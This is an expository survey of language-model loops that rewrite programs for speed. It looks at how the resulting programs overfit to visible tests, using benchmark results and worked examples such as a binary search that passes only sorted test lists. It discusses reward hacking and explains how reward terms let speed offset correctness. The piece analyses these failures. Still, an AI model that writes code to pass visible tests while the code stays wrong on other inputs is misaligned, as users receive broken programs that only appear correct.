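# Language-model loops that speed up code by running it, and overfitting to the tests they run

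## Fast programs, visible tests and held-out tests

A language model can rewrite a program to make it run faster. Often, other software runs the new version, passes the results back to the model and asks for another version. Some systems stop after two or three rounds, while others go on for hundreds. The loop needs an automatic way to check whether a faster version still works. This is usually a small, fixed set of tests, and an incorrect program can pass all of them.

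Take a program that looks for a number in a list and reports its position. The original is a linear search, which checks the elements one after another from the start, so a list of a million numbers may take a million comparisons. A model rewrites it as a binary search. This looks at the middle element, throws away the half of the list where the number cannot be, and repeats the step on what remains, which brings a million comparisons down to about twenty. Throwing away half the list only makes sense if the numbers are in ascending order, and nothing in the task promised that. (The example varies one in *ECCO* (2024), by Waghjale, Veerendranath and colleagues, a benchmark of program speed and correctness.)

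| Test | List | Number sought | Right answer | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible 1 | 2, 5, 9, 14 | 9 | position 3 | position 3 |
| Visible 2 | 1, 3, 4, 8, 10 | 7 | absent | absent |
| Visible 3 | 6 | 6 | position 1 | position 1 |
| Held-out | 7, 3, 9, 1, 5 | 3 | position 2 | absent |

On the last list, the binary search compares 3 with the 9 in the middle and discards the 9 and everything after it. It then compares 3 with the 7. No elements remain to the left of the 7, so the search reports that 3 is absent.

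Each row of the table is a test, consisting of an input and its correct output. A candidate is a version of the program that the model proposes, and a round consists of proposing a candidate, running it and returning the results. The loop may use the results of visible tests, which papers also call public or open tests. Held-out tests, also called private or hidden tests, are used only to score the final program. An overfitted program, such as the binary search above, passes the visible tests but fails held-out tests of the same specification.

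Speedup is the original program's running time divided by the new program's, so a drop from 30 milliseconds to 6 is a speedup of 5. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) averages speedup over many tasks, counting it as 1.0 when the new program is wrong or slower than the original. *PerfCoder* (2025) also assigns a speedup of 1 to wrong programs. A broken rewrite therefore scores the same as no rewrite, so an average speedup needs to be reported with a measure of correctness.

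The usual measure of correctness is pass@1, the share of tasks for which the one submitted program passes every scoring test. It is a special case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate pass@k for each task by drawing n programs, counting the c that pass, and computing 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. For k = 1 this equals c/n. Their problem set, HumanEval, has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and pass@1 counts a program as correct even if it has a bug that the tests miss.

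### The task and its gap

Hajizadeh and Jana (2026), in *EFFIPAIR*, state the task formally. Let S be a set of tests, let s_i(p) equal 1 if program p passes test i and 0 if it does not, and let e(p) be the cost of running p, for instance its execution time. The task is then to

minimise e(p) over all programs p, subject to s_i(p) = 1 for every test i in S.

The condition after the comma is a correctness gate, a check that a candidate must pass before its speed counts. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for the correctness tests in its training set-up.

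A user wants a program that is right on every valid input. Every such program passes S (assuming the tests themselves are right), but so do some programs that are wrong on other inputs. The formal task therefore allows more programs than the user has in mind, and the fastest of them is at least as fast as the fastest correct program, and sometimes strictly faster. In an unordered list, the number sought could be anywhere, so a correct program must look at every element in the worst case. The binary search doesn't, and neither does a program that stores the three expected answers and never searches. If the task is to minimize worst-case running time on long lists, the optimal solution for these three tests is a wrong program.

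More tests help only if they cover the kinds of input on which a candidate fails. Suppose a candidate is wrong on 5% of inputs and the tests are random draws from those inputs. It passes 3 tests with probability 0.95³, or about 86%, 20 tests with probability 36%, and 285 tests with probability below one in a million. But test suites are seldom random draws. The binary search would still pass if the suite had 300 sorted lists of distinct numbers instead of three.

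In practice, small test sets let wrong programs pass. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimated that the tests in its set of contest problems accepted incorrect programs 62% of the time. Generating more tests and filtering the problems cut that rate to 4%. In *OJBench* (2025), another set of contest problems, every model's score fell as the number of tests grew. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes two programs that a benchmark had marked correct but that printed different answers, 159 and 167, for the same valid list of seven numbers. At least one of them is wrong if the problem has a single answer.

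How much a held-out set can reveal depends on where its tests come from. In *Automated Code Efficiency Optimization via Agent Skill Mining*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) randomly split each task's 100 tests into 20 visible and 80 held-out ones. Such a split exposes a program that is fitted to particular visible tests, but both sets tend to miss the same kinds of input. If all 100 tests use sorted lists, for example, the binary search passes both sets even though it can fail on unsorted lists.

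Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, made the two suites different in kind. For a database, the visible tests try each type of query feature alone, and the held-out tests combine several features in one query, as the specification requires. Their measure is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out tests, or

Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c)

for a candidate c. This is the visible to held-out gap. Zhao and colleagues read any positive gap as reward hacking, that is, scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure stands for. That reading is stronger than the number supports. Combined features are harder to get right than single ones, and an honest but unfinished program would show a gap too.

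| Set-up | Visible tests per task | Scoring tests per task | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waghjale and colleagues | 3.1 | 17.3 | original tests of the problem; additional tests from the AlphaCode project |
| Hajizadeh and Jana, on the benchmark EvalPerf | 3.9 | 285 | the scoring set contains the visible tests and many more |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 | 80 | random split |
| Zhao and colleagues | 59 | 93 | single features; combinations of features |

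Some experiments have no held-out tests. On Mercury, another benchmark of program speed, the correctness gate in Hajizadeh and Jana's system uses the same supplied test cases as the official scorer, so a high pass@1 there is little evidence against overfitting.

### The loop in four steps

1. Propose: the model writes one or more candidates.
2. Run: the software executes each candidate on the visible tests and measures its time or memory.
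3. Report: the software turns the measurements into text and adds them to the model's next prompt.
4. Choose: an acceptance rule decides whether a new candidate replaces, or joins, the ones kept so far.

In the first step, the model may see only the current program, all earlier attempts, or a selection of them. Hajizadeh and Jana start from three independent drafts and run two rounds. Each prompt pairs the fastest correct candidate with a slower one of similar structure, so that the model can see which code difference goes with the difference in speed. Wang and colleagues leave out the third step. Their model writes up to eight candidates without seeing any results, and the system then uses the visible tests to remove the wrong ones and rank the rest by speed. The system does not iterate, but it still selects for speed under a fixed set of tests.

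Running a candidate program checks its correctness and measures its running time, but the time is less reliable. Shypula and colleagues timed 500 pairs of identical programs on ordinary hardware and found a mean speedup of 1.12, and 1.91 for the top 5% of pairs, although the true speedup was always 1. They therefore moved their measurements to a simulated processor. Short tests make the problem worse. Chambon and colleagues found that the original tests in their contest problems ran for 0.088 seconds on average, so a disturbance of a few hundredths of a second could change which program looked faster. They wrote separate tests with large inputs for timing and kept the original tests for correctness.

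*Seq@K* (2026) evaluates models over several attempts, with feedback that varies in detail between versions. In the shortest version, the model learns only that its last program failed. A fuller version lists at most two failed tests, with the program's output and the expected output for each, and tells the model not to hard-code those cases. A third gives the type of error but not the expected output. The prompt for the shortest version refers to "hidden tests", but they are visible tests in the sense defined above because their results guide the next attempt, even though the model isn't shown the tests themselves.

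Loops that aim at speed often also report a profile, a record of how much time or memory each line or function used during a run. For the linear search, it would show that the line that compares elements takes nearly all the time. In *EFFI-LEARNER*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2024) describe a program that finds the one number in a list that does not occur twice. A line that recounted the whole list for every element took 30,861 of the program's 31,233 microseconds. The model replaced the loop with a single pass, and the time fell to 113 microseconds. The profile came from runs on the visible tests, so it shows where the time goes on those inputs.

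Acceptance rules differ mostly in which candidates they keep. One rule always continues from the newest candidate, even if it is worse than the one before. Another keeps the candidate with the best score so far. A third keeps a pool of earlier candidates that the search can return to. Hajizadeh and Jana use a pool so that they don't lose the best correct program found so far when a revision fails. Under all of these rules, "correct" can only mean that a program passes the tests available to the loop.

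### Speeding up a program and writing one from a description

The term "code optimisation" refers to two tasks. In one, the model receives a working but slow program and has to make it faster without changing what it does. In the other, it receives a description in ordinary language and has to write a program that is both correct and fast.

Chambon and colleagues regard the first task as easier because someone has already chosen a method, whereas a model writing from a description in one go must choose the algorithm and data structures before it has any running times. The first task also has an advantage more directly related to overfitting. The slow program gives the right answer on any valid input, including inputs that no test covers, so a loop could use it as an oracle, a source of correct outputs for new tests. A description alone cannot supply those outputs and may even leave the right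 answer open. For example, on the list 4, 4, 4 the linear search reports the first position and the binary search the second. An instruction to "find the number" does not determine which is wrong, but the slow program does if its behaviour is the standard.

In benchmarks, there is slightly less reason to trust the starting program. Shypula and colleagues took theirs from contest submissions that an automatic judge had accepted, so the evidence that the slow program is correct is again that it passed some tests. It is still a much better reference than three examples, because nobody selected it for speed while testing it on those examples.

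### Errors that iteration did not cause

Under the definition above, a program is overfitted if its results show a certain pattern, whatever caused it. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, describes a binary search from a well-known programming book by Jon Bentley, who had proved it correct and tested it. It still failed on arrays of about a billion elements, because the sum of two positions exceeded the largest integer the program could store. This was an ordinary error, since no loop had fitted the program to its tests, which never included an array of that size.

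A program can be correct on every input but faster only on the timed ones. Suppose the lists contain no repeats and the number being searched for is near the end of every timed list. A linear search that starts from the last element always gives the right answer and is much faster on those lists, but it is slower than the original when the number is near the front.

Testing whether iteration itself does harm requires comparing programs before and after it, on tests that the loop never used. Researchers in automatic program repair, where software uses tests to guide bug fixes, made this kind of comparison first. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues ran two repair tools on 998 faulty versions of small student programs. Each program had two independent test suites, one to build the fix and the other to judge it. The fixes often broke behaviour that the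 first suite did not cover, and suites that covered less of the program produced more overfitting. Novice programmers overfitted to the tests about as much as the tools did.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, studied the same question with language models on 449 bugs from real Python projects. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 first attempts passed the visible test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the held-out tests. A loop of up to 15 iterations on the cases that had not passed produced 22 more fixes that passed the visible test. Of these, 14 failed the held-out tests, which raised the overall failure rate to 25.5%. With GPT-4o, the rate rose from 33.0% to 35.9%. Most of the overfitting was therefore present before any revision. The 22 later fixes came only from cases where the first attempt had not passed, which may have been harder, so iteration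 may not be the only reason so many of them failed. A language model also wrote the visible tests, and some of those were probably faulty.

A repair loop stops when the tests pass, but a loop that optimises for speed does most of its work after that point. It keeps replacing one passing program with a faster one, and the visible tests remain its only evidence that the new program is correct. It is an open question whether iterating on the same visible tests produces programs that pass them but fail on other inputs, and whether it does so more often than a single attempt would.

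## Revising one program from its test results and runtime profile

The simplest loops revise a single program round after round. The systems below differ mainly in what they show the model about how the program ran and in how strict their rules are for accepting a revision.

### Line-by-line profiles

EffiLearner, which Huang and colleagues published in 2024, works as follows:

1. The model writes a program from the task description.
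2. Software runs the program on the visible tests with two Python tools. One counts how often each line ran and adds up the time it took over all the tests. The other records how much memory was in use at each line.
3. A prompt gives the model the task description, a test case, the current program, the two profiles and some rules. The rules tell the model to concentrate on efficiency, to put its code in a marked block and to leave the test case out of that block.
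4. The model returns a complete new program, and software runs it on the visible tests.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat, up to five times in the main experiments. In *Green Code or Costly Code?*, Emami, Weigell and colleagues (2026) ran the same system on newer models and stated its acceptance rule. A revision replaces the current program if it passes the visible tests, even if it is slower.

The earlier example of finding the one unpaired number in a list shows a good revision. The model's faster program combines all the numbers using exclusive or, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where the bits differ. A number combined with itself gives 0, and the order of the numbers doesn't matter, so all the pairs cancel, leaving the unpaired number. For 4, 1, 2, 1, 2 the result is 4.

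The two programs return different results on some lists. On 4, 1, 1, 1, the old one returns 4 and the new one returns 5. The new program is still correct, because the task description guarantees that every number except the one being sought occurs exactly twice, which rules out this list. The binary search in the opening example also relied on a property of its test lists, but that property was not guaranteed by the task description. Both programs pass their tests, so the description is needed to tell which shortcut is valid.

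In another example from Huang and colleagues, a program must return the smallest number of turns that opens a lock with four numbered wheels while avoiding a list of forbidden combinations, or −1 if the lock can't be opened. GPT-4 Turbo first wrote a search that tries every combination one turn from the start, then every combination two turns away, and so on. This program took 23.6 seconds, 92% of it on the line that loops over neighbouring combinations. The revised program searches from the start and the target at once until the two searches meet, and took 3.4 seconds.

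The profile of the first program covers 100 calls, none of which ran the line that returns −1. The revised program does handle a lock that cannot open, but a revision that got this case wrong could have passed the same 100 calls just as quickly. A profile therefore also shows gaps in the tests, since the tests have not checked any line with a count of zero.

### How large the gains were, and which programs they count

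Huang and colleagues tested 22 models on EffiBench, a set of 1,000 programming problems with human solutions for comparison. Their headline result is for StarCoder2-15B, an open model. The average execution time of its programs fell by 87%, from 0.93 to 0.12 seconds. The next largest reduction was 22%, for an early version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the other 20 models achieved between 2.9% and 19.4%. The median for all 22 models was about 10%.

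These averages include a task only if both the first program and the revised one pass all of the task's held-out tests, so a revision that breaks a program cannot lower the average. Shypula and colleagues count a wrong rewrite as a speedup of 1, which would keep such tasks in the average.

The rule matters most for the headline result, an 87% reduction with StarCoder2-15B. The model's pass@1 fell from 0.7% before the loop to 0.4% after it, or from about 7 tasks out of 1,000 to about 4. The 87% is therefore an average over at most four programs, and the loop broke at least three of the seven that had been correct.

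Other models lost much less. Huang and colleagues describe the fall in pass@1 as 0 to 0.5 percentage points, which they consider acceptable given the extra speed, and attribute it to edge cases that the visible tests do not cover. But most of these models solved few tasks to begin with, so the loss looks small when measured as a percentage of all tasks. The 16 models for which they report pass@1 had about 1,440 correct programs in total before the loop and 1,401 after it, a net loss of 2.7%. StarCoder2-3B went from 16 correct programs to 12.

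Huang and colleagues tested whether the profiles helped by varying the information given to two of the models. The table gives the average execution time in seconds.

| Information in the prompt | CodeLlama-70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| First program, before any revision | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Only a request to improve the program | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Total time and memory | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Memory profile | 0.53 | 0.34 |
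| Time profile | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Both profiles | 0.47 | 0.28 |

CodeLlama-70B made its programs about 50% slower when it revised them without a profile. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better with the totals alone than with either profile alone, and having both profiles gave it a small advantage. The evidence for profiles is stronger for memory. The memory use of GPT-3.5 Turbo's programs, summed over the run, rose by 24% with only the totals and fell by 92% with both profiles.

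Huang and colleagues also conclude that the first round brings most of the improvement. This is true of both models' memory use and of CodeLlama-70B's running time, which fell from 0.52 to 0.48 seconds in the first round and only to 0.47 by the fifth. GPT-3.5 Turbo's running time fell more gradually, from 0.36 to 0.33 seconds in the first round and to 0.28 by the fifth.

### Showing the model its slowest test

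*PerfCodeGen* (Peng, Gotmare and colleagues, 2024) identifies a slow input rather than the slow line of code that a profile would show. The system first tries to get a correct program by running the model's draft on the task's unit tests. If the draft fails, the system shows the model one failed test with the error message. The model explains what went wrong, plans a change and writes a new version. The system makes only one such attempt because further attempts added little.

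The second phase begins with a program that passes every test. The system asks the model to make it faster without changing what it does, and checks the result on the tests. It then runs the new version 12 times on each test and estimates the time for each one. If t₁ ≤ t₂ ≤ … ≤ t₁₂ are the sorted times of program y on test u, the estimate is

t̂(y, u) = (t₂ + t₃ + … + t₁₁) / 10.

This is a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the smallest and largest values. If eleven runs each take 10 milliseconds and another process delays the twelfth to 130, the ordinary mean is 20 milliseconds and the trimmed mean is 10. Trimming protects against only one such delay, so if two of the twelve runs take 130 milliseconds, the trimmed mean is 22.

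The test with the largest t̂ goes into the next prompt, and the model revises the program once more. If the revision passes all the tests, it becomes the answer. Otherwise, the system returns the fastest program that passed in the first phase. As in EffiLearner, a revision does not need to be faster to be accepted. Peng and colleagues note that they could have required this but chose not to, to make the evaluation stricter. With a single draft per task, the share of fast programs from Llama 3 70B on one benchmark fell from 18.9% to 17.1%.

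When the model writes several drafts, each goes through both phases and the system submits the fastest one that passes. The next table gives the results for GPT-4 with eight drafts per task. The last column counts tasks where the submitted program was correct and at least 10% faster than the human reference solution.

| Benchmark | Tests per task, by the authors' count | Correct, without and with the loop | Faster than reference, without and with the loop |
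|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.6 | 89.0%, 94.5% | 39.3%, 46.6% |
| MBPP, short Python tasks | 3.0 | 82.2%, 93.9% | 43.5%, 56.5% |
| APPS, harder contest-style tasks | 27.4 | 57.8%, 65.8% | 1.1%, 2.0% |

The figures for APPS are low partly because the comparison is harder, since its tasks have about 27 human solutions each and the reference is the fastest of them. In all three rows, some of the gain in speed is a gain in correctness, because the programs without the loop did not go through the first phase and a program that fails its tests cannot count as fast.

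A comparison that Peng and colleagues ran with GPT-3.5 isolates the effect of the feedback better, because every method started from programs that had been through the correctness phase. On HumanEval, showing the slowest test produced a fast program for 22.2% of tasks, and reporting only whether the last revision had become faster or slower produced one for 21.6%, a difference of about one problem. On MBPP, showing the slowest test produced a fast program for 47.2% of tasks, and asking the model to analyse the program's complexity, without any timing, produced one for 46.3%, a difference of about two problems. The experiment supports asking for a faster version, but provides little evidence that the slowest test is the best thing to show.

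Peng and colleagues used the same tests for feedback and for scoring. They define their task as finding the fastest program given all the unit tests, and they warn readers not to compare their correctness figures with those of systems that hold tests back for scoring. The rise from 82.2% to 93.9% on MBPP is therefore in the share of programs that pass the visible tests, about three per task. In the first phase, the model receives a test it has failed and a request for a program that passes it. Some of the newly "correct" programs may be overfitted, and this experiment cannot measure how many.

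One of their own examples shows how little three tests can establish. The task is to average the first n cubes. The reference solution adds the cubes in a loop, and GPT-4's faster version uses the formula (n(n + 1)/2)² / n. The two methods are mathematically equal, but on a computer the loop adds exact integers, whereas the formula squares a floating-point number. Floating-point format stores all whole numbers exactly only up to about 9 × 10¹⁵. The programs agree for every n up to 13,776. At n = 13,777 the correct average is 653,833,288,417, and the fast version misses it by about 0.0001. Few users would mind, but the prompt had asked for a functionally equivalent program, and the fast version does not meet that requirement.

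### Error messages and profiles for GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, for example to multiply two matrices. Kernels are hard to write, and many first attempts do not compile, so a loop often has to report errors before it can report run times. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collects 250 kernel-writing tasks. Each supplies a working version in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and the model has to write a faster replacement.

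The software checks a kernel against the working version by running both on five random inputs of the size the task prescribes and comparing the outputs. Because the inputs are random, a kernel cannot pass by containing the expected answers, as it could if the tests used a short stored list. The check still covers only one input size and the kind of values the random generator produces.

In the refinement experiment, the model had ten turns per task. Its input always included its previous kernel. In some versions the input also included compiler errors, the correctness result and the total running time, and the fullest version added a profile of how long each operation took. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which the model produced a correct kernel that was faster than PyTorch. Level 1 tasks are single operations, level 2 tasks are short sequences of operations, and level 3 tasks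 are whole neural networks.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1, levels 1 / 2 / 3 | DeepSeek-V3, levels 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 12 / 36 / 2 | 6 / 4 / 8 |
| Ten independent attempts | not run | 11 / 14 / 14 |
| Ten turns, previous kernel only | 18 / 44 / 4 | 9 / 7 / 14 |
| Ten turns, with errors and total time | 41 / 62 / 12 | 13 / 5 / 22 |
| Ten turns, with errors, total time and profile | 43 / 72 / 18 | 19 / 6 / 14 |

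DeepSeek-R1's often-quoted rise from 36% to 72% compares one attempt with ten. A fairer baseline is the 44% it reached in ten turns without feedback, so the gain from feedback is 28 percentage points. Most of that gain came from showing the model its errors and total running time. The profile helped R1 on all three levels. For V3, it helped on level 1, made almost no difference on level 2 and coincided with a fall from 22% to 14% on level 3. On level 2, V3 did better with ten independent attempts than with any form of revision.

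Each turn of the loop continues from the latest kernel, even if it is broken, with no acceptance rule like EffiLearner's. The score counts the best kernel so far, so the curve that Ouyang and colleagues plot over the ten turns cannot go down. It shows how often the model has found a good kernel by each turn, but not how often a turn ruins a working one.

Feedback also helped more with compiler errors and crashes than with wrong outputs. Within ten turns, R1 produced a working kernel for more than 90% of the tasks on levels 1 and 2. Nearly all the kernels that still failed ran without crashing but gave wrong outputs. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that this is because a compiler error gives much more information about its cause than a report that two outputs differ.

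### Training a model on the loop

The systems so far use models as they are. Du, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Afterburner*, trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, specifically to revise programs. In each round it receives the problem, an instruction to save time, memory or both, the current program and its measured performance. It returns some reasoning and a new program. The acceptance rule is stricter than EffiLearner's. If C is a program and M its measured performance, then

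the next round starts from C_new if M_new is better than M_old, and from C_old otherwise.

Du and colleagues compared three ways of training the model for this job:

- In supervised training, it learned to reproduce the faster of two correct human programs when given the slower one. The training set had 58,833 such examples.
- In preference training, it saw a better and a worse revision of the same program and learned to make the better one more likely.
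- In reinforcement learning, it wrote several revisions of its own, and software ran them and gave each a reward R. Training then made a revision more or less likely according to (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

The reward has three parts, for format, correctness and efficiency. The correctness part is 1 if the revision repairs a failing program, 0.5 if it keeps a passing program passing, −0.5 if it leaves a failing program failing, and −1 if it breaks a passing one. The efficiency part is tanh((e_old − e_new) / e_old), where e is the time or memory used and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Halving the time earns 0.46, and no speedup can earn more than 0.76.

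Because the correctness and speed parts are added together, a gain in speed can offset some loss of correctness. Suppose the parts have equal weights and the software also times programs that fail. A revision that breaks a correct program but makes it almost instantaneous then scores about −1 + 0.76 = −0.24. That is less than the 0.5 for returning the program unchanged, but slightly more than the 0.5 − 0.76 = −0.26 for a correct revision that takes twice as long.

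The following results are for 300 test problems. The speed rank is the average percentage of human solutions that the model's program matches or beats in speed.

| Training | pass@1, round 4 | pass@1, round 10 | Speed rank, round 4 | Speed rank, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 48.3% | 48.7% | 26.6 | 26.8 |
| Preference | 51.7% | not given in figures | 28.5 | not given in figures |
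| Reinforcement | 57.0% | 61.7% | 40.8 | 45.2 |

The model trained with supervision had stopped improving by the fourth round, while the one trained with reinforcement learning was still improving at the tenth. The reinforcement-learning model also depended more on the measurements. When Du and colleagues removed the measurements from the prompt, its speed rank in round 4 fell by 6.7 points, compared with about 1.2 for each of the other two models. They conclude that training on execution results teaches a model to adapt, while imitation teaches it only fixed patterns. The larger drop fits this explanation, but the models' training sets also differed, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

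The meaning of the rise in pass@1 is less clear. The published procedure uses one set of test cases to choose between the old and new programs, then returns the final program with its measurements on the same set. If the reported pass@1 comes from those tests, it could hardly fall, because the procedure keeps the old program whenever the new one does worse on them. The tests are at least more thorough than three examples. GPT-4o wrote an input generator for each problem, and Du and colleagues kept only the inputs on which all the collected human solutions agreed.

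Chambon and colleagues, who also train models to write fast code, point out that training raised the share of Afterburner's programs that are correct but slower than every human solution from 0.33% to 7.33%. Part of this increase arises because the trained model solves more than twice as many problems, but the share among correct programs alone still grew from about 1% to 12%. The share of all programs that beat every human solution also rose, from 0.67% to 8%.

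Chambon and colleagues found that one simple way of adding running time to the reward raised their speed-sensitive score by 15% but lowered plain correctness by 2 to 4%. Their better versions use the separate large-input timing tests and calibrate the timings against human solutions. With these versions, the share of programs from a 32-billion-parameter model that were correct and ranked among the fastest 30% of human solutions rose from 13.7% to 30.9%, while correctness held steady. Their model writes each program in one go, so these experiments don't directly test revision.

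These experiments all involve single functions or kernels. In a whole software repository, the model must also find which code is worth changing. Chambon and colleagues cite SWE-fficiency, a 2025 benchmark of such tasks, on which Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote correct changes 81% of the time but achieved only 4.1% of the human experts' speedup. They do not think repository size fully explains the small speedup, since models also write slow programs for contest problems.

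### Smaller gains with newer models, and the cost in energy

The models in the first experiments are now several generations old, and their results are mainly of historical interest. In an October 2026 paper, Emami and colleagues ran EffiLearner for five rounds with 11 newer open models from the Qwen3.5, GLM, Ministral and Nemotron families, again on EffiBench.

Average execution time fell for all 11 of the 2026 models, by between 1.1% and 29%. The median reduction was 2.1%, compared with about 10% for the 22 models of 2024, probably because the newer models' first programs left less room for improvement. In 2024, GPT-4's first programs took 2.2 times as long as the human reference solutions on average, and CodeLlama-34B's took 7.8 times as long. The 2026 models' first programs took between 0.97 and 1.43 times as long. Nemotron-Nano, whose first programs were the slowest of the 11, had the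 29% reduction.

Emami and colleagues also checked the benchmark and found that 122 of its 1,000 problems had defective tests. Some tests had wrong expected outputs, some required a particular order where any order was right, and some were empty. All the defects were in the tests, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had generated, and none were in the human solutions. The team repaired the tests before running its experiments. Huang and colleagues had used the benchmark two years earlier, so some of the programs they counted as wrong may have been right.

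Qwen3.5-27B had the highest pass@1 in the new experiment, at 81%. When describing their method, Emami and colleagues say they scored the final programs on held-out tests, but when describing their results, they report a pass rate on the visible tests. Until they clarify which tests produced the 81%, it is weak evidence of performance on held-out tests.

The study was mainly about energy use. Generating and revising programs for all 1,000 problems took between 0.79 and 8.68 megajoules, or roughly 0.2 to 2.4 kilowatt-hours, depending on the model and its settings. Halving the maximum length of the model's answers saved up to 69% of the energy, although some models then produced far fewer correct programs.

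To see whether the loop repays this energy, Emami and colleagues compared the revised programs with the human solutions. They define the break-even point as

N* = E_total / (e_human − e_revised),

where E_total is the energy that the loop used and each e is the average energy of running a program once. If the revised programs use more energy than the human ones, there is no break-even point. This was the outcome for 42 of the 44 combinations of model and settings, in which the revised programs used between 4% and 886% more. The other two would break even after about 3.4 million and 64 million runs.

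In those two numbers, E_total covers all 1,000 problems, but the saving in the denominator comes from one run of one average program. If all 1,000 programs are in use, each has to run only about 3,400 times in the first case and 64,000 times in the second, which is not much for code in a busy service.

The other 42 results are harder to dismiss, but also puzzling. With the default settings, seven of the 11 models ended up with programs slightly faster than the human solutions, but almost none ended up with programs that used less energy. The averages for time and energy may cover different sets of programs. The results also depend on the baseline. The human solutions are top-rated submissions, and a developer without one would compare the revised program with the model's first draft. Emami and colleagues cite earlier work by Coignion and colleagues that made this comparison and found break-even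 points from under 100 runs to more than 200,000.

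## Searching over many candidate programs

Most of the loops described so far carry a single program from round to round, so one bad revision can replace a good program. A search keeps several candidates and chooses among them. Its designers must decide how to score candidates, which ones to keep, and how much of them to show the model.

Much of the vocabulary comes from evolutionary algorithms, an older family of methods that improve a population of solutions by selection. Fitness is a candidate's score, mutation changes one candidate, and crossover combines several. In the systems below, a language model does the mutation and crossover by reading old programs and writing a new one.

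### SBLLM: ranking, removing duplicates and borrowing patterns

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Search-Based LLMs for Code Optimization*, start from a slow program that works and from several faster versions that a model has drafted. Each round of their system, SBLLM, goes as follows:

1. Software runs every candidate on the visible tests, 2.8 per problem on average, and records whether it passes them all and how large its speedup is.
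2. The system sorts the candidates that pass by speedup, removes duplicates and keeps the top three.
3. It retrieves two examples of past optimisations from a training set.
4. The model receives the slow program, the three kept candidates with their performance, and the two examples, and writes new programs.
5. The new programs join the three kept ones, and the next round begins.

To find duplicates, the system parses each program into a syntax tree, a representation of its structure, and replaces variable names, numbers and strings with placeholders. If two passing programs then look the same, the system keeps only the faster one. This prevents three near-copies from filling the three places, but it can also discard a correct program and keep an incorrect one, a risk that Gao and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose two programs differ only in that one checks divisors up to 100 and the other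 up to 1,000, and both pass the visible tests. Once the numbers are masked, the programs look identical, so the system keeps the one that stops at 100 because it does less work, even if some valid inputs need the larger limit.

If fewer than three distinct programs pass, the system fills the remaining places with failing ones, so that the model can avoid their mistakes. It prefers those most similar to the other failures, measured by the number of edits between them.

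The retrieved examples come from pairs of slow and fast programs written by people. The system compares texts using BM25, a standard search-engine score that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. For a stored pair j, let I_j be the similarity between its slow program and the one the user wants to speed up. Let O_j be the similarity between the lines changed in the pair and the lines changed in the three kept candidates, added up over the three. Leaving out a constant that does not affect the choice, the system picks

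- the similar pattern, which maximises I_j + O_j, and
- the different pattern, which maximises I_j − O_j.

Both patterns are chosen with a preference for code like the user's, but the similar pattern uses an optimisation that the candidates have already tried, while the different pattern uses one that they have not. In one example, a candidate used the sieve of Eratosthenes, a fast way to list prime numbers, but crashed because it tried to write to an empty list. The similar pattern contained a sieve that created the list at full length, and the next candidate did the same. In another example, the candidates removed characters from the end of a string one at a time, and the different pattern showed a single call that cuts a string to length.

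The prompt asks the model to analyse the optimisations in the existing versions, which corresponds to crossover, then look for opportunities that none of them uses, which corresponds to mutation, and finally explain its plan and write the program. In one example of crossover from the paper, the slow program adds a number A to a running total ten million times and marks which remainders the total leaves when divided by B. One candidate cut the loop to B steps, since the remainders repeat after that. Another kept the long loop but stopped as soon as it found the remainder it needed. In the next round, the model combined the two ideas.

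The search ends after four rounds, or earlier if the three kept candidates include a correct, faster program and have not changed since the previous round, because the model would then receive the same prompt again. The system ranks the final candidates on the visible tests, as before, and submits the top one.

### A faster program that counts differently

Gao and colleagues illustrate mutation with a program that reads a list of contest submissions. It counts the problems a contestant solved and the wrong attempts before each solution. The slow version stores the submissions and goes through them twice. The round 2 candidate goes through them once, and the round 3 candidate also skips any problem the contestant has already solved.

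The paper's excerpts are enough to trace what each version counts for a single problem. The table is based on the assumption that the slow program adds one each time its condition for a wrong attempt is true.

| Submissions for one problem | Slow program | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong, accepted | 1 solved, 1 wrong | 1 solved, 1 wrong | 1 solved, 1 wrong |
| accepted, accepted | 1 solved, 0 wrong | 2 solved, 0 wrong | 1 solved, 0 wrong |
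| wrong, wrong, accepted | 1 solved, 2 wrong | 1 solved, 1 wrong | 1 solved, 1 wrong |

The round 3 candidate fixes the double counting of solved problems but, like its predecessor, records only whether there was a wrong attempt, not how many. It would pass any visible test in which no solved problem has more than one wrong attempt before its solution, and fail the others. Gao and colleagues present it as a further improvement, and a search with about three visible tests per problem could easily keep such a program.

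### What SBLLM gained on private tests

SBLLM's final scores come from separate private tests, an average of 95.9 per problem. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which the top-ranked program passed all of these tests and ran at least 10% faster than the original. It compares SBLLM with the best of four prompting methods that do not iterate. The tasks come from the contest programs that Shypula and colleagues collected.

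| Model | Python, best single-step prompt | Python, SBLLM | C++, best single-step prompt | C++, SBLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B | 5.0 | 7.0 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 12.7 | 26.5 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
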